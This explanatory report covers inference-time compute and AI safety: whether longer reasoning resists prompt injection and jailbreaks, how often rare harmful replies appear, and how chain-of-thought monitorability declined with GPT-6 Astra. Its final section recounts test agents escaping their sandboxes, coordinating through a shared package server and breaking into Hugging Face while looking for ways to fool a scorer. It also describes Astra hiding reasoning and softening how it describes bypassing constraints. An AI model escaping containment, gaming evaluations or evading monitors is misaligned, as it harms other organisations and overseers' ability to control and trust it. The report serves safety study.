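The companies had accepted the general principle in their frameworks before most of these releases. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests that approximate what an attacker could get from a model with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. By that standard, the critics were right that OpenAI should have tested Pro for dangerous capabilities, or tested the ordinary model with an equally strong scaffold. The framework does not require this for ordinary refusal tests, where the proxy argument is more plausible.

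In the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also tells testers to consider the scaffolding and other resources a realistic attacker would have. In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind has testers add scaffolding to a model so that they assess the kinds of systems people are likely to build with it. None of these versions sets a minimum number of tokens, dollars or agents.

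OpenAI's thresholds have the same gap. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition does not specify how long the model may take or how much it may spend. OpenAI can therefore raise its test budgets as attackers' resources grow without rewriting the rule, but a company can also choose a small budget, find no dangerous capability and still technically comply with its framework.

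Even a large test budget may be small compared with the compute some organisations can use. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes team grew to about 10,000 agents. A test with 64 subagents is weak evidence about what a team that large could do to a well-defended network.

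## Whether more reasoning makes a model harder to misuse

Extra compute helps an attacker get more out of a model, but it might also help the model resist the attacker. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They varied the task, the attacker's goal, the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning, and measured how often the model's answer met the attacker's goal. They had not trained the models against these attacks.

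In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in the prompt. The attacker controlled the passage and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Each problem has one right answer, so it was clear whether an attack had worked. For any fixed amount of attacker resources, the success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. The same happened in most settings with prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page that the model reads.

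The decline was not always steady. One attack tried to make the model give seven times the correct answer. It rarely worked when the model did very little reasoning, apparently because the model could not work out what the attacker wanted. The attack succeeded more often when the model reasoned a little more, but failed when it reasoned much more.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each prompt at the other four:

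| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. That is a real obstacle, but it is far from reducing the success rate to zero. The number of attempts hardly differed among the three middle levels, and with only 20 prompts per level, small differences are weak evidence.

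### Time to apply a rule

Zaremba and colleagues say a model can follow a safety rule under attack only if it can tell instructions apart from other text, a suitable rule exists, the model knows the rule, and it can apply the rule to a case unlike those in its training. They think reasoning time helps because it improves the last of these. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with time to think but can't repair a badly written one.

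One of o1's chains of thought shows how more reasoning can help a model resist a planted instruction. The prompt asked for 66 × 53 and told the model to ignore a marked passage, which contained repeated demands to answer 42. The model considered answering 42, then returned to the instruction to ignore the passage and worked out the correct answer, 3,498. It might have said 42 if it had answered a few lines earlier.

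This explanation also fits the main exception. When an automated attacker could reword requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the task's ambiguity. The automated grader marked one answer as harmful because it described common forms of plagiarism, although the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. Much information has both harmless and harmful uses, and a model can't find out who is asking by reasoning longer. The ambiguity also means that some of the recorded failures may not have been failures, which makes the result hard to use as evidence.

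More reasoning did help on a separate test with clearer cases. The researchers combined 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies with 35 known jailbreaks and averaged the worst tenth of the answers to each request. That average improved almost steadily with more reasoning.

The other exception is unusually long reasoning. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in the median case. In some of those cases, the model had got stuck in unproductive loops. The long reasoning may have caused the failures, or the cases may have been harder.

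### Twelve open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing, the method from *s1* described earlier, to vary the length of reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

Longer reasoning helped most models resist planted instructions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, ignored them about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at protecting a secret key in its prompt also rose, from about 60% to 80%. But more reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every reasoning budget.

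Zaremba's explanation predicts this difference. In the tests with planted instructions, the prompt included a rule against following any other instructions in the data, so a model with time to reason could go back and check that rule. A harmful request comes with no such rule, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about which requests to refuse.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

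These results are based only on the final answer. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read all of it. Wu and colleagues therefore checked the same models' reasoning for harmful content, and the trend reversed. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores dropped by 20% to 40%.

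The reversal happens because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to slip. A model might write in its reasoning that it must not reveal the key, and then quote the key. Even if the final answer is a proper refusal, anyone who reads the reasoning has the key, so the model can't undo this slip later in the text the way it could correct a mistake in its answer.

If each token has a small, independent chance p of being such a slip, the chance of at least one in L tokens is

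1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

which is the coverage formula again, with tokens in place of attempts. With p at one in 10,000, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000. Real slips are not independent, and a model that has recognised an attack may become more careful. But extending a chain can never remove a slip it already contains, so the risk can only stay level or rise.

The harm from unsafe content in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants instructions on a web page usually wants to change the model's final action, so considering those instructions in the reasoning does little harm if the model doesn't follow them. An attacker who wants a secret key or dangerous instructions may find them in the reasoning itself.

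Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy. A model that can use tools while it reasons can act unsafely before there is a final answer to check. Wu and colleagues simulated this with an open model, Phi-4-reasoning, and the share of cases with an unsafe tool call rose from 0% to about 13% as the reasoning budget increased from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest, participants extracted it from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

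### Whether the model decides before it reasons

Later work casts doubt on whether models use their reasoning to decide about harmful requests at all. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would refuse, using only the numbers inside the model as it produced its first reasoning token. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the classifier told them apart 84% to 95% of the time.

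That alone doesn't make the reasoning useless, because many requests are so clear that a model could rightly settle them at once. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Ri and colleagues stopped each chain of reasoning after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and had the model answer eight times from that point. Even at 20%, the eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. In its reasoning, the model often appeared to weigh both sides and change its mind, but about 74% of these apparent changes came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

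Turning reasoning on changed whether a model usually answered or refused for at most 30% of the prompts, and it did not make any model better at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Three models became more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. The fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused more of both. A developer who measured only harmful answers would therefore conclude that gpt-oss-20b's judgement had improved, when it had mostly become more cautious.

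Other comparisons of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off give conflicting results. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports that reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter version. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest and largest versions riskier but the middle-sized ones safer. The two studies used different questions and judges, so whether reasoning appears to increase or reduce risk may depend on the test as much as on the model.

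Reasoning seems to help models hold their position in a longer argument. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns. Most did significantly better than models without reasoning, though misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, which undermined a defence that relied on their stated confidence.

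The evidence supports a narrow version of the OpenAI result. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule in its context, such as an instruction to ignore a passage. The ability to judge whether a request is harmful seems to come mostly from training.

### Spending the compute on screening answers

A developer can also spend the compute on writing several answers and screening them for safety. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SAFFRON-1*, compared ways of doing this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter scorer that rated how safe a text was. They attacked the model with a known jailbreak and gave each method the same amount of compute. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on two sets of harmful requests:

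| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| SAFFRON-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Plain best-of-N beat both search methods, mainly because it uses the scorer much less. It scores each finished answer once, whereas a search scores every option at every step. Suppose the model writes 32 tokens and a search compares four options for each token. The search then makes 128 calls to the scorer. If the scorer reprocesses the answer so far on each call, those calls take about eight times as much computation as writing the answer, even though the scorer is only an eighth of the model's size. Scoring a finished answer once adds only about 12%. For the same compute, best-of-N can therefore generate and score roughly eight times as many answers. Storing earlier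 calculations narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

The searches got safer with more exploration. When beam search considered four options at each step instead of two, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 56%, but the compute rose 2.6-fold. With best-of-N, the success rate was about 50%, using less than a third of that compute. Qiu and colleagues add that safety questions have no single right answer, so a search can't choose an answer by voting as it can in mathematics.

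Their own method, SAFFRON-1, is a beam search with a different scorer, which rates every possible next token in a single call. They also barred the search from using tokens that never appeared in the scorer's training data, since its ratings of those would be arbitrary. This guards against one form of the over-optimisation described earlier. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on the harder set, and the experiments used one small model and answers of at most 32 tokens. The approach also protects only models that run on the developer's servers, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out the screening.

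### One in a million

Attackers can spend compute too, and a safeguard that fails at random, however rarely, will in general fail eventually for someone who keeps trying. If a model gives a certain harmful reply with a probability of one in a million, a million independent tries produce one such reply on average. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

and three million tries raise it to 95%. The tries don't have to come from one person. A service that answers billions of requests a day will produce one-in-a-million replies every day without any attacker being especially persistent.

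Generating a million replies of 500 tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations on a model with 100 billion active parameters, or a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train it. But the attacker also has to recognise the one useful reply among a million, and sending that many similar requests may draw the developer's attention.

If longer reasoning makes a harmful reply ten times rarer, an attacker needs ten times as many tries to get one. But the developer pays for the longer reasoning on every request, including the harmless ones. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more reasoning where the stakes are high, which requires a way to recognise those cases first.

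### Forecasting rare replies from small tests

Developers can't run a billion test requests before each release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, presents a way to use a small number of requests to estimate what a much larger number will bring out. A normal test records only whether each request produced a harmful reply. This method instead measures each request's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that it produces the harmful reply on any one try. A request that never worked in testing may still have a p of one in 10,000, which is useful for the estimate.

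The method converts each probability into a score

s = −log(−log p)

with natural logarithms, so that a higher p gives a higher s. It then takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line to them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the score's rarity on the other. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, predicts such a line for many kinds of distribution.

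In a made-up example, the worst request in 100 has a score of −2 and the worst in 1,000 has a score of −1.5, so each tenfold increase in requests adds 0.5:

| Number of requests | Score of the worst one | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 7% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would probably see no failure. According to the forecast, however, 100,000 requests are likely to include one that causes a failure about one time in five.

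Jones and colleagues tested the method on whether Claude models would give out dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their test sizes, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they falsely reassure developers. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, though a model's answers may not match what it would do.

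The forecasts depend on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. They also assume that future requests will resemble the test requests, whereas real attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues could check forecasts only up to about a thousand times as many requests as the test, a much smaller increase than going from a small test to billions of requests. Since reasoning effort can change the probabilities, a forecast made at one effort setting may not hold at another.

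Measuring p for very rare replies takes a lot of computation, and Jones and colleagues suggested a statistical shortcut called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put it into practice in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sampled from a version of the model altered to produce harmful replies more often, then corrected for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version, it counts as a thousandth of a reply. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

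Their results also show that testing a single answer per question can be misleading. With one answer per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe, each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions. Across 10,000 samples per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%.

### Resistance in the models of 2026

Developers now report some results by number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that none of 200 attempts to attack the model with planted instructions succeeded in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt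 figure to 57.1%.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost always. The lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and often failed on others, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would have overstated the danger in this case.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists attacks considerably better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 attacks with planted instructions, and OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, compared with 27.0% for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of such attacks, the average rate of resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures fell 18-fold, but at the new rate a thousand independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of at least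 one success. OpenAI also says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI attributes Astra's gains largely to new training against attacks, including attacks written by other models. OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and on detecting misuse afterwards. None of these comparisons changes only the reasoning effort of a single model, so they don't show how much current models' resistance to misuse depends on longer reasoning. Running the 15-attempt test at each of Astra's effort settings would measure this directly.

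## Monitoring a model's reasoning: GPT-6 Astra

An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, for example by deleting data it was supposed to keep. To catch this, developers use monitors, usually other language models that read what an agent does and what it writes while reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In January 2025 Kidd hoped that longer reasoning would make models easier to monitor, because more of their work would happen in words. OpenAI's measurements later that year largely supported this. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing down any reasoning.

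### Why hard problems leave written steps

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to show what it is going to do: models tend to write out their reasoning, and they have to do so to solve hard problems.

The second reason follows from the limit described earlier: a model can carry out only so many sequential steps in one pass, and it needs a written token to take the result into the next. If a problem takes S steps in sequence and one pass can do at most L of them, the model has to write at least

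S/L − 1

tokens of working before its answer. A problem with 400 steps takes a model with 80 layers at least five passes, so it has to write at least four tokens of working. A monitor can read those tokens.

The guaranteed minimum is tiny, however. Four tokens can carry at most 68 bits, and nothing in the argument requires them to be readable English. Models usually write far more than the minimum, but further training could weaken this tendency. The argument also doesn't cover harmful acts that take little thought, such as an agent deleting a folder. The more a model can work out in one pass, the fewer problems require it to write anything.

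Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for mentioning a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision, which rewards good reasoning steps, might make models safer but may require training on the chain of thought, which could make the chain less useful to a monitor. Korbak and colleagues called monitorability fragile for such reasons and recommended using monitoring alongside other safety methods.

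### What longer reasoning adds

In December 2025 Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measured how much a monitor can learn from an agent's work. The monitor reads a record of the work and answers a question to which the researchers already know the answer. They used three kinds of test:

- Intervention: the researchers change the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the answer.
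- Process: the agent solves a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- Outcome: the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

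Monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor. The models were generally monitorable, though not perfectly. Reinforcement learning had not made them much harder to monitor, at least in the training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max that the researchers examined.

A weak model monitoring a stronger one also did better when it spent more compute on reasoning, and it gained more from the extra reasoning when it could read the agent's chain of thought. Asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the agent's reasoning about those questions also raised the score. Guan, Wang and colleagues later released most of the test data and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so outsiders can run many of the tests.

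The study also suggests that a developer can make monitoring easier without losing capability by running a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large model at low effort. This takes more computation overall. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens, and one with 20 billion needs 10,000. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations and the small one 4 × 10¹⁴. The small model therefore uses twice as much computation and produces ten times as much reasoning to inspect. This works only where the small model can match the large one, and Snell's experiments suggest that it often can't on the hardest questions.

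### How Astra compares with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran an updated version of the tests on Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, and compared the results with Sol's. In the system card's charts of combined scores, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the reasoning, although the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra also scored significantly lower at most lengths when the monitor saw everything, but higher when it saw only actions and final answers. Part of that last difference was real, because Astra's answers more often acknowledged a planted hint, but OpenAI attributes other parts to flaws in the tests.

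Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra's chains often left out or played down the evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap was especially large at medium effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol. In three of the tests, it largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, so running Astra at higher effort should reverse much of the decline.

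Longer reasoning would not make Astra as easy to monitor as Sol in every case. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented them as independent conclusions. The gap with Sol remained in this test even when the chains of thought were long. In some coding tasks, Sol wrote that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra tended to describe the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not take the milder wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but it makes monitoring harder whether or not it is deliberate.

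OpenAI also measures controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding a certain word. A monitor can trust the text less if the model can shape it at will. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 2.7% of the time in its reasoning, compared with 61.9% in its final answers. OpenAI called the low scores of that generation good news. Astra's are much higher, as the table shows, along with its ability to solve problems without written reasoning:

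| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability in OpenAI's tests, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability in AISI's tests | 48% | 93% |
| Mathematics problems solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Astra's control over its own reasoning still weakens as the reasoning gets longer, which is another reason to expect longer chains to be more trustworthy. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. People can generally follow it, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra sometimes succeeded on tasks that need little reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the long reasoning that harder tasks require.

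OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests indicated that Astra respects security and safety restrictions better than Sol. Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI's monitor, which judges behaviour by reading the chain of thought. In the simulation of employees' coding tasks described earlier, it flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. But a model that writes less incriminating reasoning could get fewer flags without behaving better. Results based on the models' actions are more convincing. In simulated office work without special instructions about when to ask for approval, the rate of harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, was 18.8% for Sol and 3.4% for Astra.

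### Reasoning that never becomes text

Every language model does some computation in each pass that it does not write down. To measure how much, AISI has models answer competition mathematics problems immediately. The last measure in the table is AISI's estimate of how many minutes a strong student would need for the problems that a model solves half the time. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, the estimate is now about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for the models tested before it. AISI cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

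Earlier progress was much slower. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The horizon doubled about once a year and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5. At that pace, getting from Sol's 3.6 minutes to Astra's 30.9 would have taken about three years.

A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, ran Astra on 37 of these tests, which cover many subjects besides mathematics. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the tests had too few problems it could not solve. The usual method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, which the researchers did not believe. They then added ten imaginary tests with problems of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption,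 but it roughly agrees with AISI's figure. The same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

A horizon of 30 minutes describes problems that Astra gets right only half the time. It doesn't mean that Astra can secretly plan for half an hour. For an 80% success rate, the follow-up's estimate drops from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half. Astra's ability is also uneven. Without written reasoning, it could follow a chain of ten linked facts perfectly but solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles.

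Astra also benefits from filler text. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 89%. The numbers probably help by giving the model more places to compute in parallel, but a monitor can't learn from reading them what the model computed.

OpenAI's account of Astra's monitorability does not describe a design that loops internally like those in the first section. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain the change in controllability, but it does not say whether architecture contributed to Astra's ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

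OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some changes in architecture improve a model's ability to reason without writing. So does lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers pretrain models to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress in pretraining also lets models do more without writing.

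The evidence on reinforcement learning is less consistent. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on model-generated text. Controllability also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, but in earlier models it had fallen with more reinforcement learning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that reasoning becomes easier to monitor early in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and found that this depends strongly on the training data, particularly its diversity. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought by grading it. If that is right, avoiding such pressure is not enough to keep a model monitorable.

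More reasoning at inference time generally makes a given model easier to monitor, but better pretraining has the opposite effect because the model needs less reasoning for the same task. Users also have good reason to prefer shorter reasoning, since it is faster and cheaper.

### What it costs to read everything

Long reasoning helps with oversight only if a person or another system reads it. A monitor performs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads, as an agent does for each token it writes. A monitor that reads everything once therefore roughly doubles the computation if it is as large as the agent, and adds about 10% if it is a tenth of the size. In practice, reading a token tends to take less hardware time than writing one, because the hardware can process many tokens of an existing text at once.

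To stop an agent before it does harm, the monitor has to check each action as it comes. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and writes 1,000 tokens at each. If the monitor rereads the whole record at every step, it reads

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens

to check a record of only 100,000. Storing its earlier computations would save most of this work. Reading only the latest steps would also be cheap, but the monitor might miss a plan spread over many steps. If the monitor reasons before each verdict, that costs extra too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for customers comes "with significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

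Only automated monitors can read everything that a large team of agents writes. A monitor with 10 billion parameters could read all the text from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents once using 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a tenth of the computation used to write it, if the agents' model had 100 billion active parameters. Comparing the agents' records to catch faults that arise between agents would take more.

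People still have to investigate every alarm. In OpenAI's simulation with Astra, six in 10,000 tasks contained a serious unauthorised action. At that rate, a monitor that catches all six but also flags 1.5% of the harmless tasks would raise about 156 alarms, of which 150 would be false. Extra compute for the monitor is therefore most useful if it reduces false alarms.

The follow-up study of Astra's horizon tested Astra as a monitor on 263 questions about sabotage by agents. Astra had to answer immediately, which keeps the monitor's own computation low. At the same false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw both reasoning and actions, but only 54% when it saw actions alone. Reading the reasoning can thus help a developer catch much more sabotage with little extra computation, as long as the reasoning contains the evidence.

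Outside overseers may not see the model's reasoning at all. OpenAI gives ordinary users summaries instead of the raw text. AISI had intended to use these summaries to monitor its own tests, but found that up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

### How long monitoring will remain useful

Monitoring still catches a good deal of misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the model's reasoning. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher, said in May that, in his personal view, oversight was "pretty decent" and overseers could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things. Taylor also listed reasons why this might not last, above all that models were becoming more capable. Subtle misbehaviour is harder to detect from actions. An agent that deliberately does poor safety research may look just like one that makes honest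 mistakes, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of the difference.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found by December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that within a year, reading the chain of thought will very probably no longer serve its present purpose. OpenAI gives no date but says that similar declines in future generations of models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

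Readers of the horizon estimate disagreed about how much silent reasoning is dangerous. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to think about escaping, and that an agent could repeat such thoughts any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning if the companies are moderately competent, but also found the trend extremely concerning.

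Repetition has limits, because a model has to write down the final result of one pass before later passes can build on it. A plan that takes many hours should therefore leave traces in the agent's reasoning, messages or files. But the traces will become sparser as models do more in each pass. Developers have good reason to keep reading chains of thought now, especially at high effort, because those of the next generation may well be harder to read. They should also treat a harmless-looking chain from Astra as weaker evidence than the same chain from Sol.

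OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitors that examine the numbers inside the model and methods that get a model to confess. It says it will not accept a further decline beyond a limit that the card does not specify, unless there are new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper with Korbak, has warned against a race into unmonitorability.

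Outsiders would need comparable figures from every developer to notice such a race. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects what the model does, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

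## A long test run that left its bounds: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in its cybersecurity tests. In July, without being told to, agents in one of those tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the internet, which raises the question of whether the large compute budget caused the escape.

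### From a test task to another company's servers

The test was ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark mentioned earlier. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a specified flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the limit of its models' abilities, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and gave some agents enough budget to run for days. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software from a package server that OpenAI ran and all the agents shared.

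OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a Redwood Research employee, describes what followed. On 8 July some agents, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave each other messages on the package server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found a way through the server to the internet. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. About 700 agents then took part in the attack.

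The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied private test data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI said at first that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions. METR found that most of them hoped to find clues there about how to fool a scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they spent days looking for ways around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have submitted their calculated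 flags at once for full marks.

METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than the sequence of events. Its three investigators had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used about $400,000 in free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR noticed that it often adopted the agents' point of view.

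### What the compute contributed

OpenAI found that the longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to agents that used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort", in some cases far more than OpenAI's products allow. According to METR, the agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of other agents and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

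Still, this doesn't show how much risk each extra hour adds. An agent that runs longer also has more time to come across a board that others have set up. OpenAI had METR withhold the exact budgets, so outsiders can't calculate how steeply the risk rises with compute.

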